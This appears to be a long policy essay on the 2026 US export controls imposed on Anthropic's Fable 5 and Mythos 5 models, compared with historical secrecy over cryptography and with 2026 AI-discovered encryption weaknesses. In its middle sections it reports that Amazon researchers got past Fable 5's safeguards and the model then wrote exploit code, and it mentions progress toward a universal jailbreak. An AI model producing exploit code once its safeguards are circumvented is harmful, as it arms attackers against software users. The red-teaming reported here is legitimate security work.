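These exclusions protect open science, but they also mean that the regulations burden developers who are already being careful the most. If a company posts a model's weights for anyone to download, the weights fall outside the regulations, even though a foreign army can now download them too. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers and vets its customers, the regulations can still apply because it has published nothing. Similarly, a new attack on encryption can qualify as fundamental research if its discoverers mean to publish it, but not if they mean to keep it secret.

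The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had the same gap. The law firm Perkins Coie explained that the rule's new controls on model weights covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations but did not cover published weights. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, complaining of "burdensome new regulatory requirements". Thirteen months later, the same administration sent a letter imposing broader restrictions on a single company.

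### The letter of 12 June

Three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Anthropic's other models remained available.

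Officials call this an "is-informed" letter because Commerce uses it to privately inform one company that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and public restrictions often follow. Before this one, Commerce had never sent a letter that covered all foreigners.

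*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a section of the 2018 Act that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that officials feared this kind of military-intelligence use.

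The letter followed a report from Amazon, a Project Glasswing member, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, according to S&P Global (2026), but insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call."

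Anthropic thought the report showed very little. In its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit code. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, Chinese intelligence officers could already do this work without Fable, so the order did not keep the capability from them. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's question about what attackers already have, that would have been a strong reason against the order.

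Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the report down. Officials did not explain their concern in public, but they could reasonably have worried that one small gap in the classifiers might be a sign of larger ones, since classifiers are the main thing separating Fable from Mythos.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the Commerce Department then lifted the controls. Officials who feared undiscovered gaps should have taken little comfort from a repair to the one they knew about. Anthropic also writes that the department's own AI testing centre tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

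Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem before the order. Anthropic had said in a statement on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence and that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern.

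### The less restricted model came back first

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the partners were more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. A source quoted in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) said many were Fortune 500 companies.

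The second letter let approved organisations regain access to the version without cybersecurity classifiers, but Fable 5, the version with classifiers that Anthropic had built for the public, stayed unavailable for the next few days. This makes sense if officials trusted a list of approved organisations more than they trusted the safeguards. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day as the letter is consistent with this, although OpenAI had received only a government request and no known licence requirement.

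Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In an X post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that nobody needed a licence any longer, even for deemed exports. Fable 5 returned the next day.

S&P Global's report of the July hearing describes the reversal as partial. That description fits the letter of 26 June better than it fits the withdrawal, though some Glasswing members still lacked access to Mythos 5 afterwards. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to restore the model to the remaining members at home and abroad, even though a licence was no longer required.

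Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to any model that advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, before releasing it. It promised to assign technical staff to work with the government's testers, set aside computing power for them, and show officials its reports on attackers before publication. Anthropic had already been doing some of this work for nearly two years. The new classifier also slightly inconveniences ordinary users by flagging more harmless requests during routine coding.

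### Is remote use an export?

When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, the weights stay on a server and only text comes back. In his letter, Lutnick treated this as a release of controlled technology. BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote use is not an export as long as the provider does not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Companies across the industry relied on these opinions, and Mayer Brown found them still posted on the BIS website in June.

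Congress also seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Crowell & Moring (2026) noted at the time that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. Legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has, so the vote does not settle the question, but it weakens Commerce's case.

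The government could have argued that a model like Fable differs from ordinary cloud software because it can give a foreign customer something new. Accounting software processes the customer's own accounts, whereas a model can find a flaw and write an exploit that a military might value as much as a blueprint. Mayer Brown allows that Commerce may have been targeting these offensive outputs, not claiming authority over AI models in general. That would justify controlling certain answers, but the letter covered all of them, including routine writing help.

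Both grounds also have gaps. The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, but Lutnick did not identify that item. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the licence requirement applied equally to Canadians and Russians.

The section on emerging technologies requires public notice and consultation between agencies, and the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed those requirements. Kessler later told the House that the letter had not gone through an interagency review because "is-informed" letters do not need one. He may be right about such letters in general, but that does not explain how Commerce could rely on the emerging-technology section and skip the steps it requires.

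Commerce had a more open instrument. Mayer Brown points to a temporary category, 0Y521, that lets BIS control a new item quickly by publishing a description of it. In 2020 BIS used it for software that helps train neural networks to analyse maps and satellite images. Lawyers writing in Law360 explain that the government must then propose the same control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export rules. Publishing a category would have shown every developer which capabilities worried the government and given allies some say in whether to adopt the control.

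A court could have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, had built its platform on Fable 5, and some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Among other claims, it argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, according to the summary of the complaint in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

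The controls were gone a week later, and Legion then dropped the case. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) and mentions no ruling on the merits. Commerce can therefore send another such letter on the same disputed grounds. If Commerce settles with the company within three weeks, the next lawsuit will probably be dropped too.

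### How voluntary is the review?

At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next AI company to come forward. Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that companies are now aware of this when they decide whether to use the process in the president's executive order. President Trump had signed that order on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has three main steps for developers:

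- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one with advanced abilities in cyberattack and defence.
- It can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
- It can work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. So the government gets the capability first, then the chosen companies, and then perhaps everyone else. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials and using a classified set of tests. The NSA was reportedly already using Mythos for offensive work, so the agency making this decision also wants such capabilities for itself.

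Commentators disagree about whether any of this is voluntary. Lawyers at Alston & Bird stress that the order disclaims any authority to require licences. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reports industry fears that a voluntary system will later become mandatory. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes an existing "de facto" licensing system.

The text of the order supports Alston & Bird's reading. Developers "would be able to" take the three steps, but no clause obliges them to. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The drafting history also supports this reading. Roll Call (2026) reported that the administration had considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea. BGR notes that a draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14.

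But section 3(c) limits only what section 3 itself authorises. Section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including export control. A developer can lawfully refuse the review, but Commerce can then send it a letter like the one Anthropic received, so after June the review is less voluntary in practice than it is under the order.

Developers also have trouble finding out what they are volunteering for. The order gave agencies 60 days to write the framework, and they met the deadline at the start of August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and Conner found it unpublished in mid-October. Conner could not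 tell which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says that developers can do little to challenge a decision that their model is covered, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard. Outsiders therefore cannot check the terms on which officials and developers decide who gets a withheld capability.

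Anthropic's April list left out defenders such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order directs the Homeland Security Department to help them get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also requires the government to protect the confidentiality and intellectual property of models it receives and to guard against insider threats.

### Who gained and who lost

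Different groups lost the two models together in June but got them back at different times.

| Group | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers, American or foreign | No Fable 5 | No Fable 5 | Fable 5 restored |
| More than 100 approved US organisations | Neither model | Mythos 5 allowed, including for foreign employees | Both models |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Barred from both | Allowed Mythos 5 | Allowed both |
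| Foreign Glasswing members | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5; Anthropic still negotiating over Mythos 5 |

American companies did better than foreign ones, but not all did equally well. The approved organisations got the stronger cybersecurity tool back after two weeks. Legion and many other American firms could legally let their American employees use Fable, but they lost access to it because Anthropic could not tell those employees from anyone else. The government gained a good deal, because it got commitments from Anthropic and showed every other developer how quickly it could act.

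Within Anthropic, the letter barred only foreign staff from using the models without a licence. The restriction lasted two weeks and presumably affected some people who had helped to build the models. Anthropic could only apply for licences or try to persuade Commerce to reverse its decision. Any developer that hires internationally now has to consider that a similar letter could suddenly bar its foreign researchers from using its models.

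Allied governments and companies lost access though nobody had accused them of anything. Anthropic announced new Glasswing members in more than 15 countries on the day Trump signed the order, and ten days later those members could not use its newest model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities.

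The UK's AI Security Institute was still evaluating the models when it lost access to them, according to The Next Web. Its staff had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable. The government issued the order in response to a gap in the safeguards, but the order stopped one of the few outside teams capable of finding more gaps.

Suppliers of open-weight models gained a selling point. *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the analyst firm Constellation Research, advised that companies may need open models they can own, because the US government can have a frontier model pulled with almost no notice. Chinese companies such as Moonshot publish some of the best open models.

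The immediate gain was probably modest. Fable was back within three weeks, Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, and a cautious customer could also choose an American open-weight model. But a foreign bank choosing a supplier in July had to consider the new risk that Commerce could cut it off from Fable without warning, whereas a copy of Kimi on the bank's own servers would keep running.

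## Classification and prior review in cryptography

American and British officials spent decades trying to keep the mathematics of cryptography to themselves. Until the 1970s, almost everyone who did advanced work in the field worked for a government, so classification was enough to keep it secret. Then academics without security clearances began to make the same discoveries. The NSA and other US agencies responded with secrecy orders on patents, voluntary review of papers before publication, and export limits, but their control continued to weaken.

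Some of the people who kept the secrets later wrote about them, and their accounts make it possible to measure how far ahead the insiders were. Ellis describes the work he and his colleagues did at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. Coppersmith (1994) does the same for IBM in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

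| Discovery | In secret | In public | Insiders' lead | Earlier work disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible in principle | Ellis, GCHQ, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | Over 6 years | 1997 |
| A working method using large primes (RSA) | Cocks, GCHQ, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | Over 3 years | 1997 |
| Key exchange | Williamson, GCHQ, written up August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months on paper | 1997 |
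| Digital signatures | Nobody, as far as is known | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | None | |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Murphy, then Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years | By 1994 |

### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

In ordinary encryption, the sender and the recipient share a secret key, and someone has to deliver it to them. By the 1960s the armed forces needed so many keys that managing them had become difficult. James Ellis assumed, like everyone else, that the two sides had to share a secret key. He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from the Bell Telephone company, which suggested that a person receiving a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the recipient could subtract the noise he had added. The recipient needed no secret from the caller, because he took part in the encryption himself.

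Ellis proved that written messages could work the same way, but he was weak in number theory and left others to find a practical method. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out the product N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends back the remainder. Reversing this requires P and Q, and the method is secure because they are hard to work out from N. RSA, which three MIT researchers published in 1977, is the same method except that the power doesn't have to be N.

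Malcolm Williamson then found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Suppose they publicly choose the numbers 5 and 23. One secretly picks 3 and sends 10, the remainder when 5³ (125) is divided by 23. The other secretly picks 7 and sends 17, the remainder for 5⁷. Each then raises the number received to their own secret power and divides by 23 again. Both 17³ and 10⁷ leave a remainder of 14, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper who has seen 5, 23, 10 and 17 must work out one of the secret powers to get the key. This is easy when the divisor is 23 but very hard when it is hundreds of digits long.

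Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published this exchange from Stanford in November 1976. Williamson had thought of it some time before, but he did not write it up until August of that year, two months after Diffie and Hellman described the general idea at a conference.

The NSA also knew GCHQ's secret. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the NSA's history centre, an NSA official assessed the damage in an October 1976 memorandum subtitled "A Non-Secret". After GCHQ's announcement, the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that outsiders did not know whether the NSA had made the discovery itself before the British told it about theirs.

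Classification failed to keep public-key cryptography secret because it binds only people who have received the secret, and Diffie and Hellman had worked out the method from unclassified material. There was no leak or theft like the one that later exposed EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool. GCHQ still stayed silent about its own earlier work for another 21 years. In 1982 Diffie took GCHQ's James Ellis to a pub in Cheltenham and asked how he had invented the method. Ellis replied, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" He died in November 1997, a month before GCHQ told the public.

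GCHQ had a lead of more than six years but did not think of digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message and are one of the most valuable uses of its discovery. Schneier notes the omission in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* and attributes it to GCHQ's work on military problems, where the needs of businesses and strangers do not come up. He also writes that GCHQ missed the use of its discovery for managing keys, but that can't be right if Ellis's account is accurate, because Ellis started from that problem.

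### The hidden strength of DES

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. IBM offered one that grew out of its work on cash machines, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. The Bureau published the whole cipher, but IBM did not explain its design choices. Hellman and other critics suspected that the NSA, which had advised on the design, had arranged for it to have a hidden weakness.

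Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, eventually explained the silence. By 1974 his team knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes in the key using exclusive-or (⊕), an operation in which adding the same value twice cancels it. For messages a and b and key k, (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b, so the attacker can follow the difference between the messages without knowing the key. The difference then passes through lookup tables called S-boxes, where some output differences are more likely than others. With enough pairs of messages, the attacker can use these odds to work out the key.

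IBM chose the S-boxes in its cipher, DES, to weaken differential cryptanalysis as much as possible. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir used this attack on the full cipher years later, they needed about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages of their own choosing, all encrypted by the victim's machine, which made the attack impractical. IBM could not explain its S-boxes without revealing the attack, which was powerful against many other ciphers. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design reasoning secret to protect an American advantage over other countries.

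That secret lasted longer than GCHQ's. Outsiders worked it out by attacking FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against FEAL in 1988, Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, credit FEAL with prompting the first version of their attack. FEAL's designers had no published warning of the attack, while DES users were protected against it for about 16 years, though most of them had never heard of it.

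There is better evidence that IBM strengthened DES than that the NSA secretly did, though people often tell it the other way. Coppersmith credits his own team at IBM and does not say when the NSA learned of the attack. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the NSA "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes and that IBM made all the decisions.

The NSA's influence on key length is much clearer. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, cites declassified documents showing that the agency wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the agency and IBM compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key takes 1/256 of the work of a 64-bit one. At a workshop in 1976, most participants thought a machine to try every key would cost $10 million to $12 million and need between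 six months and ten years to finish.

Few organisations except governments would have paid for such a machine. Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, told Corrigan-Gibbs that the aim was to protect companies and individuals against anyone "other than a country with a dedicated effort". Any clever rival could have exploited a mathematical shortcut, so the NSA had good reason to want it closed, whereas a short key favoured whoever had the most money for computers, which at the time was probably the NSA.

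The secrecy reduced trust in DES because IBM could not answer the charge of a hidden weakness without disclosing the attack. The critics were wrong about the S-boxes but right that the NSA had pushed for a weaker key. In a 1979 speech, Inman called the allegation that his agency had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false".

### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the professional body that had published Hellman's papers, warning that publishing cryptography might break arms export rules. The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own, but Hellman had to take the threat seriously. Hellman had already asked NSA staff which topics to avoid, and they would not tell him, presumably because a list would have shown which topics involved secrets.

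Stanford's lawyer advised that publication was legal and that the university would defend Hellman in court, but added, "we can't go to jail for you." The lawyer thought a professor could survive a prosecution better than a student, so in October Hellman presented two of his students' papers at a conference at Cornell while the students stood beside him on stage. Nobody prosecuted them. By then, a prosecution would have come late to contain the research, since the inventors of RSA had offered to mail their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

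Patent law gave the government a stronger power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, and anyone who disobeys faces a fine or up to two years in prison. In October 1977, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied to patent an encryption device invented by one of its professors, George Davida. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), six months later he received a letter invoking the Act. The National Science Foundation, also a federal agency, had helped pay for the invention.

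In the second case, Carl Nicolai and three others invented a voice scrambler for telephones and CB radios that would sell for about $100. Time reported that the NSA first offered them research contracts and then consulting work. They refused both, and then could not get their patent.

The NSA had been divided over an order, according to a declassified account quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The agency's researchers and the staff who protect American communications opposed the order. One official wrote that so many similar systems were public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations staff wanted the order, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security".

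A secrecy order bars an inventor from selling an invention or telling anyone about it, so the knowledge stays with the inventor, the patent examiners and the agencies that reviewed it. The orders that Nicolai and Davida received in 1978 each covered only one application, and everyone else in the field was still free to publish. Nicolai fought his order hard, and according to one commenter, both men later received ordinary published patents. Secrecy orders remained in use, with 5,915 in force at the end of the 2020 fiscal year.

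### What 11,000 secret patents cost

The government had used the same power on a far larger scale during the Second World War. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) examines more than 11,000 patent applications that the US Patent Office ordered secret from 1940, about one in every 25 filed. In cryptography, the office ordered 45% of applications secret over the whole period and 71% in the peak year. Applicants could not appeal. In November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the orders at once, which gave Gross conditions close to those of an experiment.

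He first compared firms' patenting before and after the war, according to the share of their wartime applications that officials had made secret. The estimates below cover firms that already held patents in a field and received at least one secrecy order there. They show how much less likely a firm was to file any patent in that field if officials had made all its wartime applications secret rather than almost none.

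| Period | All firms | Firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–50 | 27 percentage points | 67 points |
| 1951–55 | 30 points | 65 points |
| 1956–60 | 25 points | 40 points |

Gross found no clear effect of secrecy on contractors to the government's wartime research office, who had a customer that could use secret work. Small companies without such a customer could neither sell nor discuss their inventions, and many left the field for at least 15 years.

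He then looked at whether other inventors built on the secret work. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 stayed secret for months. Among firms without government research contracts, later inventors were nearly 15% more likely to cite the secret patents of 1945 than those of 1940, after adjusting for differences between years and technologies. The gap came mainly from inventions filed three or four years after the original, and it faded later. Inventors seem to have missed several years of follow-up work but not to have lost the ideas permanently.

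Secrecy also reduced sales. Gross searched the chemical company Du Pont's catalogues for new chemical terms from patent titles. About 10% of terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

Wartime patent secrecy worked. Until 1945, new words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in other patents or in books than words from ordinary titles, and then their use jumped. Wartime officials controlled much of each sensitive field and most inventors wanted their side to win, advantages that Inman lacked in 1978.

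Gross's estimates have limits. Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so secret and ordinary patents differed from the start. Some firms may have kept inventing without filing patents, although small firms reacted most, which suggests that they cut research. He could not estimate how much the secrecy orders reduced American invention as a whole. The orders he studied ended after a few years, and he leaves open whether permanent ones would do more damage.

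### Prior review by agreement

After the Meyer letter, Inman sought a law restricting cryptographic research, but the proposal made no progress in Congress. He then visited universities to ask why academics cared about encryption. The only private buyers he knew of were drug dealers. Researchers in California told him that businesses would soon need encryption for their computers and that the government was not going to supply it.

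The NSA and academic cryptographers eventually agreed on voluntary prior review. Authors could send papers to a board of five, with NSA members in the minority. Hellman voted for the plan, but Davida opposed any controls on academics. In practice, the reviewers asked for few changes, and in one case the NSA helped Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, get a secrecy order on a patent application lifted.

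Prior review let the NSA see papers early if researchers were willing to send them. The final decision stayed with the author, so the NSA could delay a paper only if the author agreed. Inman said that the arrangement lasted a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The field had grown from a few dozen academics who knew one another into an industry, which was too much for a review board to handle.

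The NSA also worked less visibly, by advising the National Science Foundation on grant applications. An internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs records with regret that the agency approved the grant behind RSA because the proposal was too general for anyone to "spot the threat". Inman later obtained a promise that the Office of Naval Research would coordinate its grants with the NSA. The Senate committee had found no NSA pressure on the Foundation to refuse grants. Outsiders cannot easily check that finding because, although inventors are notified of secrecy orders, agencies often don't have to explain why they rejected a grant proposal.

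### Export limits and Bernstein's lawsuit

By the 1990s anyone could read about strong encryption in a library, and the government was mainly trying to keep it out of exported products. Most products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the list of munitions in 1996, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The 56-bit key of DES has about 65,000 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. American companies could therefore sell strong encryption at home but usually had to sell something much weaker abroad. Their foreign competitors did not face this restriction, and by 1994 about 1,950 encryption products were available from 33 countries.

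Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher he had written, including its source code. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995, and in *Bernstein v. United States* a federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. The government then moved most encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel also ruled for Bernstein, by two votes to one, because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and authors had no prompt way to get a judge to review the refusal.

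The ruling never became binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, and in January 2000 the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the constitutional question. Legion's lawsuit over Fable ended in much the same way.

The export limits weakened for commercial as well as legal reasons. They held back American software companies without keeping the knowledge from foreigners, who already had it. Those companies had more influence in Washington than a few professors had in 1978.

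### Weak keys that outlived the rules

To meet the export rules, programmers had built a deliberately weak mode into the software that secures web connections. Many servers kept it after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers published two attacks that exploited it. The first, FREAK, attacked connections that used RSA, and the security site Darknet attributed it to faulty implementations. Logjam attacked the key exchange that Williamson, Diffie and Hellman had invented, through a flaw in the protocol that browsers and servers use to communicate securely.

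*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Halderman and colleagues, describes Logjam, an attack in which someone positioned between a browser and a server could trick them into using the export mode. The public modulus in that mode, the 23 in the example above, was only 512 bits long. After a week of calculation on one such modulus, the researchers needed only about a minute to find the secret behind any exchange that used it. About 8.4% of the most popular secure websites were vulnerable, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same modulus, so that week of work exposed about 7% of popular secure sites. Browser makers responded by rejecting short moduli.

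The government had meant the weak mode for foreigners, but by 2015 an attacker could force it on an American's connection to an American bank. In the 1990s few organisations, probably including the NSA, could have broken a 512-bit exchange. Twenty years later a group of academics could do it in a week.

### The NSA's fears in hindsight

Inman had worried that foreign governments would adopt the new methods and that his agency would no longer be able to read their messages. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that adoption was much slower than he had expected: "You had a supply but no demand for it." Hellman noted that people who did use strong encryption often made mistakes that let an intelligence agency in. According to Bomgardner, "the cryptologic world did not end", and the NSA went on doing its job, often with help from academics like Diffie.

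Inman changed his mind about the larger question. He said that in hindsight he would have asked how quickly the researchers could get their systems into use to protect companies' information as well as the government's. He cited the theft of F-35 fighter designs as an example of the harm that weak security outside government can cause.

His and Bomgardner's judgments deserve some weight because both come from the side that had wanted secrecy. They are hard to check, since any record of what the NSA could no longer read is probably still classified. The NSA was also partly responsible for the slow spread of encryption. Export limits and an encryption standard with a short key kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for more than twenty years after Diffie and Hellman's paper, and nobody can tell how much the agency would have lost without these restrictions.

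## The encryption weaknesses AI companies found in 2026

In the 1970s, the NSA faced academics who had discovered cryptography on their own and wanted to publish it. In 2026, AI companies made the discoveries and took the most serious ones to the US government themselves. Anthropic published other results that year, which was fairly safe because they concerned encryption that nobody used yet or an attack that nobody could carry out. The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld concern encryption that protects the internet today.

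### HAWK and the lattice papers

On 28 July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. Experts had been examining HAWK for two years. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys in bits, which reduces the attacker's work by far more than half.

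HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com (2026). Nobody had deployed it, so publication gave attackers nothing to attack.

The four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November came closer to systems in use. An unreleased Claude model found the results, which concern lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and an attacker has to solve a problem such as finding the grid point nearest to a given spot. This is easy on graph paper and, as far as anyone knows, very hard in hundreds of dimensions. The main post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, are ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating pattern keeps the keys short but might also help an attacker.

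Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The other describes a new attack on certain structured-lattice problems, which would need a quantum computer. As keys get longer, the attack's running time grows much more slowly than that of an exponential attack, so in theory it would be faster for long enough keys. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported that at the key sizes people use, it would need far more computing power than older attacks that are already impractical. Steve Bellovin, a veteran security researcher, wrote in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the attack hardly matters in practice unless you own a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe".

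Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that, before publishing, Anthropic showed the results to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside cryptographers. The group concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve and advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic had also written the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so readers did not have to trust the company's mathematics.

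This was prior review, much like the voluntary arrangement Inman reached with academics, except that the reviewers did not work for the NSA and told the public what they thought. The group kept the finding to itself for a short time before everyone had it. The findings that caused alarm two days later went through no such process, as far as outsiders can see.

### Who knew about the unpublished findings

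On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that "in recent months" their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet. The companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms. They also withheld the dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported the weaknesses.

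*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives the best available account of the timing. The companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but had not yet done so.

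That sounds milder than "found weaknesses", but both descriptions can be true. A mathematical weakness can make a key much easier to break and still leave an enormous amount of computation. If that is the case here, only a few organisations could use the method, even if others stole it. The companies that found it are among those few because they own some of the world's largest computers.

Outsiders can reconstruct the list of holders roughly as follows.

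| Holder | Since when | What it appears to know |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI | "Recent months" | The methods and the affected algorithms |
| Google | Not public | Its own, lesser progress |
| NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Discussions began in the summer | What the companies reported |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | 3 December at the latest | That the discovery is valid, and probably which algorithms it affects |
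| Cloudflare | 3 December at the latest | The contents of a briefing |
| Some academic cryptographers | Not public | Unclear; they have reportedly promised secrecy |
| The public | 2 December | That weaknesses exist and that it should change its encryption |

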